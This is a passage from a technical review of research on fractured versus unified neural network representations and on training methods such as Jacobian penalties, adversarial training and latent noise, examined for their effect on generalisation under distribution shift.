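The evidence is also narrow. It consists of three pictures from a site that published thousands, and an evolved network had generated each target image, so a compact, orderly solution was certain to exist. Nobody knows whether a comparable solution exists for a photograph or a body of text.

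In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human users and rewarded it for matching particular Picbreeder images. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the original networks for those images. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent. The evidence is only suggestive, because a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

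Human judgement seems to have mattered for Picbreeder's pictures. Earle and colleagues, who include Akarsh Kumar, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which process both images and text. The models' pictures were less varied and less sharp than those in the human archive. The default system scored 0.614 on a measure of how widely the pictures varied in appearance, about the same as a random baseline at 0.612. Giving the models a pool of 1,000 personalities raised the score to 0.665 but filled the archive with nondescript, noisy images. The researchers did not try to reproduce the quality of the networks' representations, so their results do not show whether human choices also made those representations unified.

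### The argument for large models

Kumar and colleagues use the skull as an analogy for everything a large model does. Each pixel corresponds to a possible question, and its colour to the answer. With enough training data, a model could answer almost every question correctly and still have fractured internals, just as the trained network draws a perfect skull despite its own fractured internals.

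Kumar and colleagues expect the damage to appear where data are sparse. If training covers the whole left side of the skull but only a few pixels on the right, a network that uses one encoding for both sides can fill in the right side from what it learned on the left. A network that encodes each side separately can fill the gaps only with whatever shape its right-hand units happen to produce. By the same reasoning, a language model with several unconnected ways of doing arithmetic may not apply any of them to an unfamiliar problem. They worry most about the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little text to learn from.

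They also suggest how fracture could arise in large models. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first and everything else built on it. But a language model encounters arithmetic and calculus at the same time. It needs some arithmetic to predict text about calculus before it has learned general arithmetic well enough to use, so training rewards separate shortcuts for calculus. As evidence that such shortcuts exist, they cite GPT-3's counting errors, which depended on the objects being counted, and an analysis of a model trained on the board game Othello. That model had learned many rules for particular squares rather than the general rule for flipping pieces.

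The reasoning about sparse data is plausible, but the skull experiment does not test it, because no pixels were missing. A direct test would remove most of one side of the picture from the training data and measure how well the network fills it in. The evolved skull could not serve as the comparison, because it was not trained on pixels. The test would need a training method that produces unified networks from the incomplete data alone.

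Outputs alone also cannot show whether a model's representations are fractured. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's counting error, and Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have merged its ways of counting, or it may have kept them separate and covered more cases. If errors count as evidence of fracture but correct answers are compatible with it, testing the hypothesis requires examining the model's internals.

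They acknowledge that scale could help. A network trained on two skulls, then four, then eight might eventually encode symmetry once, perhaps through a late simplification like the one in grokking, but they had not run that experiment. They are also undecided about mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised subnetworks. This design could keep unrelated concepts apart, or it could make several subnetworks learn the same concept separately.

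### Depth and connectivity

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), an independent group, studied whether the architecture explains the difference between the skulls. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, they trained similar picture-drawing networks and looked for compositional solutions, meaning ones built from reusable parts. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, randomised its weights and retrained it, many hidden units became symmetric. The symmetry appeared only with suitable training settings, and the retrained network never recovered the full order of the original.

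Similarity-based pruning was an attempt to find good wiring without copying it from evolution. The method compares the drawings of all the units in a layer. If two drawings are nearly the same, it deletes one of the units at random, retrains the network and repeats. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving units had clearer, more symmetric drawings. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect, so sparsity alone was not enough to produce it.

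To measure the effect, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the answer was yes. Networks from the standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Similarity-based pruning gave 0.05 to 0.07 with the weakest optimiser and 0.18 to 0.28 with the strongest, but the evolved originals scored 0.57 to 0.86, so wiring accounts for only part of the difference.

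The score measures compositionality imperfectly. A weight passes if changing it has no visible effect, so a network could score well through redundancy instead of reuse. Like the original weight sweeps, the score also measures the property that Picbreeder's users indirectly selected for.

The score also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each picture when Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers and kept everything else fixed. They propose estimating the best depth from how poorly the picture compresses as a PNG file, since a complicated picture may need more steps to assemble. The estimate has a margin of error of six layers either way, which is wide given that a change of three can remove most of the effect.

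Their theoretical explanation compares two volumes in the space of possible weights: the volume of compositional solutions and the volume of all solutions that fit the picture. In a wide or deep network, there are many more ways to build redundant copies of each part, so compositional solutions should make up a smaller share. For P parts, width W and L layers, their proposition limits this share to

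W! / ((W − P)! · W^(P(L−1))).

The idea is reasonable, but the mathematics does not support all the conclusions. For the predicted best size, with three parts, a width of 6 and two layers, the formula gives 120/216, or about 0.56. The table of predictions gives 0.0026 for the same case because it uses the exponent PL instead of P(L−1). With the exponent in the proposition, the upper limit for two layers actually rises with width. Both figures are upper limits, so neither can support the further claim that almost every solution at the best size is compositional.

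A simulation provides better support for the effect of width. Small networks learned to add together up to three striped patterns. The share that developed a dedicated unit for each pattern was highest at a width of 6 and fell as the networks got wider. The best depth was less sharply defined. The training set contained all eight possible combinations of stripes, so again there were no new inputs.

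Do and colleagues present their work as relevant to failures under distribution shift, but their "out-of-domain targets" are additional pictures for networks to learn, not shifted inputs for a trained network. Another result is more relevant to large models. When one network had to draw three different pictures, the same pruning method no longer produced clean units. This weakens the hope that more varied training data alone will unify concepts, although three unrelated pictures are a poor test of what training on many similar skulls would do.

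### Unified factored organisers

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to produce unified representations by gradient descent. Two of its four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also wrote the paper that proposed the hypothesis, so the work develops their own idea rather than testing it independently. The paper starts from the observation that the drawings of the evolved units are simple and resemble one another, which should make them easy to compress.

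The main network is trained together with a small autoencoder, the unified factored organiser (UFO), which learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. Depending on the version, the UFO receives either one unit's activations across many inputs, which for a CPPN form the image that unit produces, or a whole layer's activations for a single input. Its bottleneck holds just two to four numbers, so it can reconstruct only activations that follow a simple shared pattern.

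The main network minimises a composite loss,

L = L_task + λ · L_aux,

where L_task is the usual error on the task and L_aux is the organiser's mean squared reconstruction error. The weight λ starts at zero and rises early in training, which gives the main network time to begin fitting the data. Before the organiser receives the activations, Sheppard and colleagues rescale each unit's values to have mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, the main network could lower L_aux just by shrinking its activations. With it, an organiser that always returned zero would have an error of 1, so L_aux is roughly the share of the variation that the organiser fails to reproduce.

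Each training step first updates the main network to reduce the composite loss, with the organiser fixed, and then updates the organiser to improve its reconstructions, with the main network fixed. If the organiser learned from all the activations, the irregular ones would dominate its updates because they produce the largest errors, and it would gradually stop penalising them. It therefore learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, and the main network has to make the rest fit the organiser's reconstructions. At a setting of 10% and a batch of 512 inputs, the organiser learns from about 51 inputs for each unit or layer.

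Sheppard and colleagues first applied the method to the Picbreeder butterfly. Successful runs produced more symmetric hidden units than ordinary training did, and many units showed the butterfly's main shape. Success depended on the random starting weights, and poor settings left the butterfly badly drawn. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The ordinary network also contained some symmetric units, which suggests that evolved and trained networks differ in degree rather than in kind.

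Activations can also be easy to compress without being unified. The version that compresses individual units produced many near-copies of the same drawing. These copies could themselves be a sign of fracture, and similarity-based pruning would delete them. The butterfly experiment is good evidence that the method makes activations more regular, but weaker evidence that each concept now has a single encoding.

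### Faster grokking on division

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a standard example of grokking. In this task, x/y is the number z for which z times y leaves the same remainder as x after division by 97. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. With 97 choices of x and 96 non-zero choices of y, there are 9,312 problems. They trained the network on half of them and counted grokking as complete when the network first answered at least 99% of the other half correctly.

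The organiser compressed either the activations of hidden units or the attention weights, which determine how much the transformer draws on each symbol in the problem. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking over eight runs. Runs with weight decay stopped after 150,000 steps and runs without it after 4 million.

| What the organiser compresses | Steps with weight decay | Steps without weight decay |
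|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 98,000 | 1,255,000 |
| Each attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs grokked) |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| A layer's hidden units for one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |
| Each hidden unit across problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs grokked) | No median (1 of 8 runs grokked) |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the organiser was 114 times faster than a baseline with no regularisation, but weight decay by itself already cuts the baseline's time about 13-fold, from 1,255,000 steps to 98,000. The organiser on its own was about 9 times faster than weight decay, and two of its eight runs never grokked.

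The controls show that selective updating contributes to the speed-up. When the organiser learned from all the activations, the best median with weight decay was 38,000 steps instead of 8,000. An organiser with fixed random weights also helped in some cases, taking 33,000 steps when it compressed a layer's attention weights. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the narrow bottleneck and doesn't require the organiser to learn about good representations.

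These figures are in training steps, and each step takes more computation with an organiser. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the organiser's settings by trial and error, but fixed weight decay at a value that gave reliable grokking in about 100,000 steps. A baseline tuned for speed might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a 12-fold difference over eight runs, with controls that isolate part of the mechanism, is good evidence that pressure towards regular activations can speed up generalisation on this task.

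The experiment provides little evidence about distribution shift. The test problems are the half of the table left out of training, so they are new to the network but come from the same distribution. On average, each divisor appears in about 48 training problems with different values of x. The network has to combine familiar numbers in new pairs, a milder version of the blue square problem from the first section, but no number or region of the table is missing from training. A stronger test would, for instance, withhold every problem in which both numbers exceed 70, or train on pictures with large areas missing.

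The narrow bottleneck could even be harmful under some shifts, because it may cause over-compression like that in Chou and colleagues' image classifiers. Modular division cannot reveal this harm, since the training and test problems need the same information. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that organisers may be most valuable where data are scarce, the setting that matters most for the original hypothesis. So far, they have tried organisers only on small networks and small, fully specified domains.

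## Experiments that change the training objective

A unified factored organiser adds a term to the training loss to try to improve the representation. Researchers have tried many other added terms, often on larger networks and with test inputs that actually differ from the training data. Most of these experiments change several things at once, so when a network is more reliable, a smoother representation is only one possible cause.

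### Variational autoencoders

Of the three autoencoders that Shrivastava and colleagues compared, only the variational one did not spread its latent points over surfaces with different dimensions. The usual explanation is a term in the variational loss. A variational encoder gives each latent coordinate a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. The loss is

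reconstruction error + β · Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

where the sum runs over the latent coordinates and β was 0.8. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each bell curve is from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Without the KL term, the encoder could make every σ tiny and put the means far apart, so each image would again become a single point with gaps around it. The KL term penalizes this. A coordinate with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 adds 6.3 to the term, while one with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5 adds only 0.44. The encoder therefore maps images to wide clouds that overlap near the origin, and the decoder has to produce a reasonable picture from any point in a cloud. Where the clouds of two images overlap, the best output is a compromise between them, so the picture changes gradually from one to the other.

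This mechanism smooths the decoder and fills gaps between latent points, but Shrivastava and colleagues measured rank, which is only loosely related to either effect. The variational network's constant rank of 48 is the highest the matrix can have, since it describes 128 channels at only 49 positions. A matrix of random numbers would almost certainly have the same rank. A constant rank therefore rules out one kind of irregularity but does not show that the latent points form a gently curved surface.

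They also added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 to the test images. Reconstruction quality fell as the noise increased for the convolutional and denoising networks, and stayed constant for the variational one. But the first two networks also differed from the variational one in their reconstruction loss and in having a direct connection from the input image to the latent layer, which could carry pixel noise straight into the latent points. Varying β in a single architecture would show how much the KL term contributes.

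### Imposing a spectrum

In 2020, Nassar and colleagues tried to control the variance spectrum directly. Their penalty pushed the ranked variances of a layer towards the 1/n pattern of mouse visual cortex. From the tenth variance onwards, the penalty uses the ratio ρ of each variance to its target and adds

(ρ − 1)² + max(0, ρ − 1).

The penalty is 0.75 for a variance 50% above its target and 0.25 for one 50% below, so it mainly discourages spectra that decline too slowly.

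On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units resisted two standard gradient-based attacks much better with the penalty than without it, although its training included no adversarial examples. The researchers then took a fully connected network with three hidden layers and whitened the middle one, rescaling its activations so that every direction had the same variance. This made the network more fragile. Adding the penalty to the last hidden layer restored a 1/n tail there but not the robustness.

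Whitening probably does damage by amplifying directions along which activations vary little. If the standard deviation along a direction is only 0.01, whitening multiplies activations along it by 100, including any disturbance an attacker has introduced. Later layers could shrink that direction again, but a penalty on the last layer's spectrum does not require them to. Even without whitening, penalising only the last layer did not help the fully connected network, but penalising all three layers did. In a convolutional network, penalising the last layer alone was enough.

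The spectral criterion does not explain these gains well. The penalty made the one-layer network more robust, but it also spread the variance across far more directions than in the ordinary network, which is a step towards roughness by the criterion. A penalty on the slope of the loss protected better against attacks, and the networks trained with it did not have 1/n spectra. Both penalties made the networks respond to broader, smoother patterns in the image, so reduced steepness is a more likely cause than the spectrum itself. The evidence comes from three random seeds per network on a very easy dataset.

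### Penalising the Jacobian

A more direct way to reduce steepness is to penalise the Jacobian of the whole network, from pixels to class scores. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, added the sum of its squared entries to the loss, with a small weight. For MNIST the Jacobian has 10 × 784 entries, and computing it exactly takes one backward pass for each class. They estimated the sum in a single pass by picking a random direction in the space of scores, computing the gradient of the scores along it with respect to the pixels, and multiplying the gradient's squared length by 10. This estimate equals the exact sum on average, and training with it took only about 1.3 times as long.

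A small convolutional network was trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, with lower resolution. The table compares the penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Training method | Size of the Jacobian | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 32.9 | 98.9% | 80.4% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% | 81.9% |
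| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% | 81.3% |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1% | 85.7% |

The network with the Jacobian penalty was the most resistant to random pixel noise, and it withstood adversarial attacks better than a network trained on simple adversarial examples. The cause is very likely smoothness and not just smaller scores, because an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary showed that the boundary had moved farther from the test images.

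On USPS, by contrast, a small Jacobian was not the main reason the network got better at reading a different set of digits. The Jacobian penalty reduced steepness about 30-fold but raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Weight decay raised accuracy more, even though it left the network four times as steep as the Jacobian penalty did. Combining all three methods gave the highest accuracy, although the combined network was no smoother than the one trained with the Jacobian penalty alone.

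*Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a penalty on the slopes of individual layers. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed, while accuracy on corrupted images improved, most of all for high-frequency noise. Smoothing should help with this noise because it consists of many small pixel changes, which have little effect on the output of a flat function. However, the penalised network also had a differently built classifier on top, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

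When the direction of a shift is known, smoothing the network only along that direction can work better than smoothing it in all directions. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (2026) simulates inputs that drift steadily along one direction. By the end of the drift, the average loss was 0.189 with standard training, 0.172 with a penalty on slopes in all directions and 0.136 with a penalty on the drift direction alone. The two penalties reduced steepness along the drift almost equally, from 41.5 to 2.17 and 1.85 respectively. The general penalty probably did worse because it also flattened the function in directions that mattered for prediction.

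*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) shows why a classifier performs worse when flattening reduces its Jacobian to zero. A ReLU network computes Jx + b near an input x, where J is its Jacobian at x and b is an offset. If J is zero, only b can separate the classes, and weight decay keeps b small.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces sensitivity without penalizing slopes directly. At each training step, an attack searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered images with their original labels. In the standard version, introduced by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the attack changes the image in many small steps along the gradient and moves it back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside.

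*Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that the changes needed to fool an adversarially trained network on MNIST were so large that they visibly altered the digits, for example by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on their adversarially trained networks also changed what people reported seeing in photographs, even though the altered images differed from the originals by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The outputs of these networks still change steeply in some directions, but those directions are closer to the ones that matter to human vision.

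The improvement usually comes with lower accuracy on ordinary images, as *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) notes in its review of earlier work. One reason is that the network can no longer rely on the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, because an attacker can easily erase them. Classifying every image in a neighbourhood correctly is also harder than classifying one image, and generally requires a larger network.

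Moayeri and colleagues' own results concern spurious correlations, where adversarial training can make matters worse. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that in the training data two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal the correct answer y, but only x₁ will remain reliable. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An attacker who can move the input by a straight-line distance ε can change the prediction by at most

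ε · √(w₁² + w₂²).

With weights of 1 and 0 this is ε, and with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.71ε. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but adversarial training favours the second because it is less steep. If x₂ later becomes −1 while x₁ and y are 1, the first model still predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. Splitting the weight between the two inputs makes the second model smoother, but also makes it less reliable when x₂ changes.

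The effect depends on the type of attack. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε, the prediction changes by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), which is ε for both models. Spreading the weights therefore doesn't lower this limit unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. For example, if x₂ were 3y, a weight of 1/3 on x₂ alone would fit the data and limit the change to ε/3.

Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they also relied more on backgrounds than ordinarily trained classifiers did. The effect was stronger when the attacks used in training were limited by straight-line (L2) distance. Because of this reliance, the classifiers did worse when familiar objects appeared in unfamiliar settings. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data improved accuracy under attack, as long as the correlations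 still held at test time.

The results for adversarial training are better on new tasks. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks were less accurate on their original task, but their features transferred better to other datasets than those of normally trained networks. A network can rely more on backgrounds and still have features that are useful for new classes, because a linear probe can learn new weights for them.

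### Noise in the latent space

Adding random noise to latent points during training also acts as a smoothness penalty, this time on the readout r. If the noise along one latent direction has a small standard deviation s, the expected squared error is approximately

(r − y)² + s²(r′)² + s²(r − y)r″,

where r′ and r″ are the slope and curvature of the readout along that direction. The middle term is a Jacobian penalty of weight s². *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) derives a similar result for classifiers and adds the noise mainly to latent directions that carry spurious cues.

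*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that learn from rewards and see only images. These agents often fail when the background or lighting changes, even though the task is the same. Each agent has an encoder and a policy head, the readout that chooses its actions. The researchers trained an agent on a simple platform game with a fixed appearance. They then changed the background, added moving distractors or altered the look of the agent's character, without changing the state of the game.

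The changes moved the latent points mostly along directions that already varied a lot in training. The ten most variable directions, out of 256, accounted for 85% to 96% of the squared displacement of the average latent point. Because appearance was fixed in training, those directions must have encoded things like the character's position and the layout of obstacles. A new background therefore changed the policy head's input partly as a new position would. This is entanglement in the sense of Kumar and colleagues, and a smoother encoder would not necessarily remove it.

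Their remedy adds noise during training along the most variable directions, in proportion to the normal variation along each. In the platform game, noise of about 0.9 standard deviations worked best and raised the peak score under changed appearance by up to 20%. In five games from Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels, agents trained with the noise ended with higher scores than the same agents trained without it, although a different method was clearly best in one game. In a simulated task where a robot opens a door, the average reward was about 20 with the noise and 13 without it. The researchers chose the strength and timing of the noise separately for each game, which may make the method look better than it is.

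Zelezetsky and colleagues argue that the choice of directions is essential, because agents did worse with equal noise in every direction than with no noise. The comparison does not settle this. The equal noise had a standard deviation of 1 even in directions where activations barely varied, so it would have masked any information there. A fairer control would use the same total noise in randomly chosen directions.

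A flatter policy head plausibly explains the gains, but noise this strong also has effects that the small-noise formula doesn't describe. When noise makes a direction unreliable, the head can learn to get the same information from other directions, which would also help when a new background shifts the first one. The advantage shrank when the researchers inverted all the colours or combined several changes, which moved latent points outside the familiar directions. That would happen if training prepared the head only for the directions that receive noise.

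### The tunnel effect

Ordinary training, with no added penalty, can also produce a representation that is too compressed. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear probe to every layer of image classifiers. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In the remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely rose while the rank of the activations fell to about 10, the number of classes. Activations for images of the same class drew together and the classes moved apart, much as in neural collapse.

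They then kept the network frozen and trained new probes to recognise ten unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and declined through it, roughly tracking the rank. Training on fewer classes produced a longer tunnel, and adding layers to fully connected networks lengthened the tunnel but not the part of the network before it. These results fit the explanation that later layers discard information not needed to predict the original labels, but they do not prove it, because layers differ in more than rank.

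Masarczyk and colleagues used only small images and three families of networks. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks under varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. Their main measure is the second-to-last layer's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the best layer's. For example, if the best layer scores 60% and the second-to-last scores 45%, the network retains 75%. Thirty-nine networks had strong tunnels, retaining less than 80% on average, and four had essentially none.

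Several ordinary choices strongly affected the average share retained. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised it from 64% to 78%. Going from 11 to 17 layers in one architecture lowered it from 89% to 69%. In networks trained on small images, removing two early steps that shrink the image raised it from 65% to 84%. With the number of training images fixed at 10,000, dividing them into more classes greatly reduced the effect. Adding more images per class made less difference. Of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, most had no tunnel, and two versions of ResNet-50 had only weak ones.

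The tunnel effect therefore does harm in some training set-ups, but it is not a general property of deep networks. It is also mostly unrelated to roughness. The layers that lose accuracy on new classes make the representation more compact, and the changes that help, such as training on more classes, encourage the network to keep more distinctions.

### Controlling neural collapse

If compression is the problem, preventing it should help with new classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tested this idea in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They also tried to keep a benefit of collapse, which is that tight clusters can make unfamiliar inputs stand out. Their networks have an encoder whose features should stay spread out, followed by a two-layer projector whose features should collapse.

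To spread out the encoder's activations, the researchers scaled each latent point to length 1 and added a penalty equal to the average of −log(distance to the nearest other point in the batch). Halving that distance raises a point's penalty by about 0.69, however close the points already are, so the penalty grows without limit as the points approach complete collapse. To encourage collapse in the projector, they fixed its weights in a symmetrical pattern instead of training them, and scaled its output to a constant length.

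They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets. With the VGG17 architecture, probes on the encoder misclassified 41.9% of images from the new datasets, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary network. To measure how well the network detected unfamiliar images, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and calculated the share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. That share fell from 94.9% to 65.1%, a large improvement but still a poor result. The error on the original classes rose slightly, from 12.2% to 12.6%.

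The encoder and projector specialised as intended. Probes on the projector had an error of 66.4% on the new datasets, compared with 41.9% for the encoder, but the projector was much better at detection. Letting the projector's weights train normally raised the detection error from 65.1% to 74.0%, so fixing them contributed to the projector's advantage. This is better evidence that collapse helps detection than a correlation between layers would be, although the study of feature collapse described earlier found that a penalty encouraging tight clusters harmed detection. The results may conflict because the collapse here happens in the projector, which leaves the encoder's features spread out.

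The gain on new classes may come from a change in normalisation. Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales each image's activations without using the rest of the batch. When they went back to batch normalisation and kept the rest of their method, the error on new datasets was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's 49.5%. Group normalisation did reduce collapse in the encoder, so less collapse may still explain part of the gain. But the full method lowered the error of a small vision transformer, which would not normally use batch normalisation, by only 0.05 points.

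## Measurements on trained vision models

Researchers can measure the latent spaces of trained networks on familiar images and check whether the measurements predict performance after a shift. Chou and colleagues did this for shifts to new classes.

### Effective dimension and utility

For each class, they take the cloud of latent points in the network's second-to-last layer. They call the cloud, with the space between its points filled in, an object manifold, although it need not be a manifold in the strict sense. To measure how well separated the clouds are, they consider projecting them onto random subspaces with fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension N is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds at least half the time. It is given by

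N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of clouds, D their effective dimension, R their spread relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and Ψ their utility, which lies between 0 and 1. All three measures give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

Two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9 have a critical dimension of 20/1.8, or about 11. Reducing D to 8 lowers it to about 9. The original classes are easier to separate when their clouds have fewer dimensions, so training favors removing dimensions.

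Utility falls when clouds shrink without becoming much easier to separate. If R drops to 0.1 while D stays at 10, the formula gives N · Ψ = 20/101, or about 0.2. Separating two clouds takes at least one dimension (N ≥ 1), so Ψ is at most 0.2. Low utility therefore suggests that the clouds have shrunk further than the task required.

The participation ratio is a simpler measure that uses only the variances λ of a cloud along its principal directions, not the task. It equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 4 for four equal variances but about 1.6 for variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1.

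### Equal training accuracy, unequal transfer

Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers from five architecture families on CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they tried two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on the training set and reached 88% to 95% on the test set. They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to classes from CIFAR-100 or downsized ImageNet.

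Probe accuracy varied widely even among networks with similar CIFAR-10 accuracy, and it was lower where effective dimension and utility were lower. This held across network sizes, both optimisers and both new datasets, and also when the measurements came from the training images alone. The participation ratio was also a strong predictor of probe accuracy, while CIFAR-10 accuracy and the network's average confidence were weak or inconsistent predictors. Numerical rank, the measure from the work on the tunnel effect, predicted well in most settings but failed in a few, such as one VGG network with a standard optimiser.

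These are correlations across training settings. A high learning rate, for example, could compress the clouds and also harm the features in some other way. Higher dimension is also not always better, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds and generalise poorly. Dimension is informative only among networks that already do the original task about equally well.

### Two sets of weights for each architecture

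A harder test used networks that other people had trained. PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that a set would transfer better if both its effective dimension and its utility were higher by more than the measurement error, and made no prediction otherwise. They then fitted linear probes on nine other datasets.

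For RegNet_X 1.6GF, a convolutional network, the older weights had an effective dimension of 11.35 and a utility of 0.935, compared with 9.19 and 0.908 for the newer ones. The rule therefore favoured the older weights, although their ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points lower.

| Dataset | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.4% |
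| Flowers | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Food | 72.4% | 68.0% |
| Plant and animal species | 39.3% | 32.7% |
| Places | 44.3% | 43.5% |
| Cars | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| Textures | 68.6% | 67.1% |
| Aircraft | 40.4% | 23.0% |
| Skin lesions | 79.5% | 78.3% |

The prediction was right for eight of the nine datasets. The exception was pets, probably because ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so training on it preserves the distinctions required to classify this dataset. The newer weights lost the most on aircraft and cars, where classes differ in details that ImageNet's labels mostly don't capture.

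Overall, the rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy, but that figure (67 of 180) covers all 20 architectures on nine datasets, while the 126 comparisons cover only the 14 architectures for which the published results list a prediction. On the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy is right about 40 times, or 32%, so the geometric rule's advantage is slightly larger than the published figures suggest.

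ImageNet accuracy always favours the newer weights, so its poor score means that the older weights usually transfer better. Always picking the older weights would be right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), which makes the geometric rule's result look less impressive. The rule gets seven more comparisons right, all from a single architecture, a Wide ResNet, for which it correctly favoured the newer weights. It also helped to identify when the choice mattered, since the older weights won 72% of comparisons where the rule favoured them and only about half where it made no prediction.

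The comparisons are not independent either. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, and the rule was right for 81% of their comparisons. For the three vision transformers, it was right for only 12 of 27. Their two sets of weights also come from different training procedures, one that fits a linear readout to a frozen pretrained encoder and one that retrains the whole network on ImageNet.

Other measures of compression did about as well as effective dimension and utility. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% across single measures and pairs, including neural collapse and the participation ratio. The evidence supports a general link between compressed class clouds and poor transfer, but doesn't favor one measure of compression. The damage is also reversible with retraining. When Chou and colleagues retrained whole networks on flowers or cars, the older and newer weights reached similar accuracy,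 although the older ones sometimes learned faster.

The link did not extend to corrupted images. When the CIFAR-10 networks classified noisy, foggy or pixelated versions of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of their performance, though it was not reliable for every corruption. This is probably because corrupted images still belong to the original classes, so over-compression does little harm. The study therefore provides evidence about over-compression and new classes, but it did not measure roughness.

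### Accuracy on the line

The result for corrupted images fits a broader pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models on ordinary test data and on various kinds of shifted data with the same set of classes. For many shifts, the two accuracies had a nearly linear relationship across models, so a model's ordinary test accuracy almost determined its accuracy on the shifted data.

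The relationship between the two accuracies is closest to a straight line when both are on a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains.

| Training data | Shift | R² |
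|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
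| CIFAR-10 | Equal random noise in every direction | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues derive such a line from a simple model. Two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds centred at μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. On the probit scale, a linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), which is the distance from a class centre to the boundary in standard deviations. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and moves the centres a limited distance in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so the move barely changes the accuracy. The new probit accuracy is then close to α/γ times the old one, whatever θ is.

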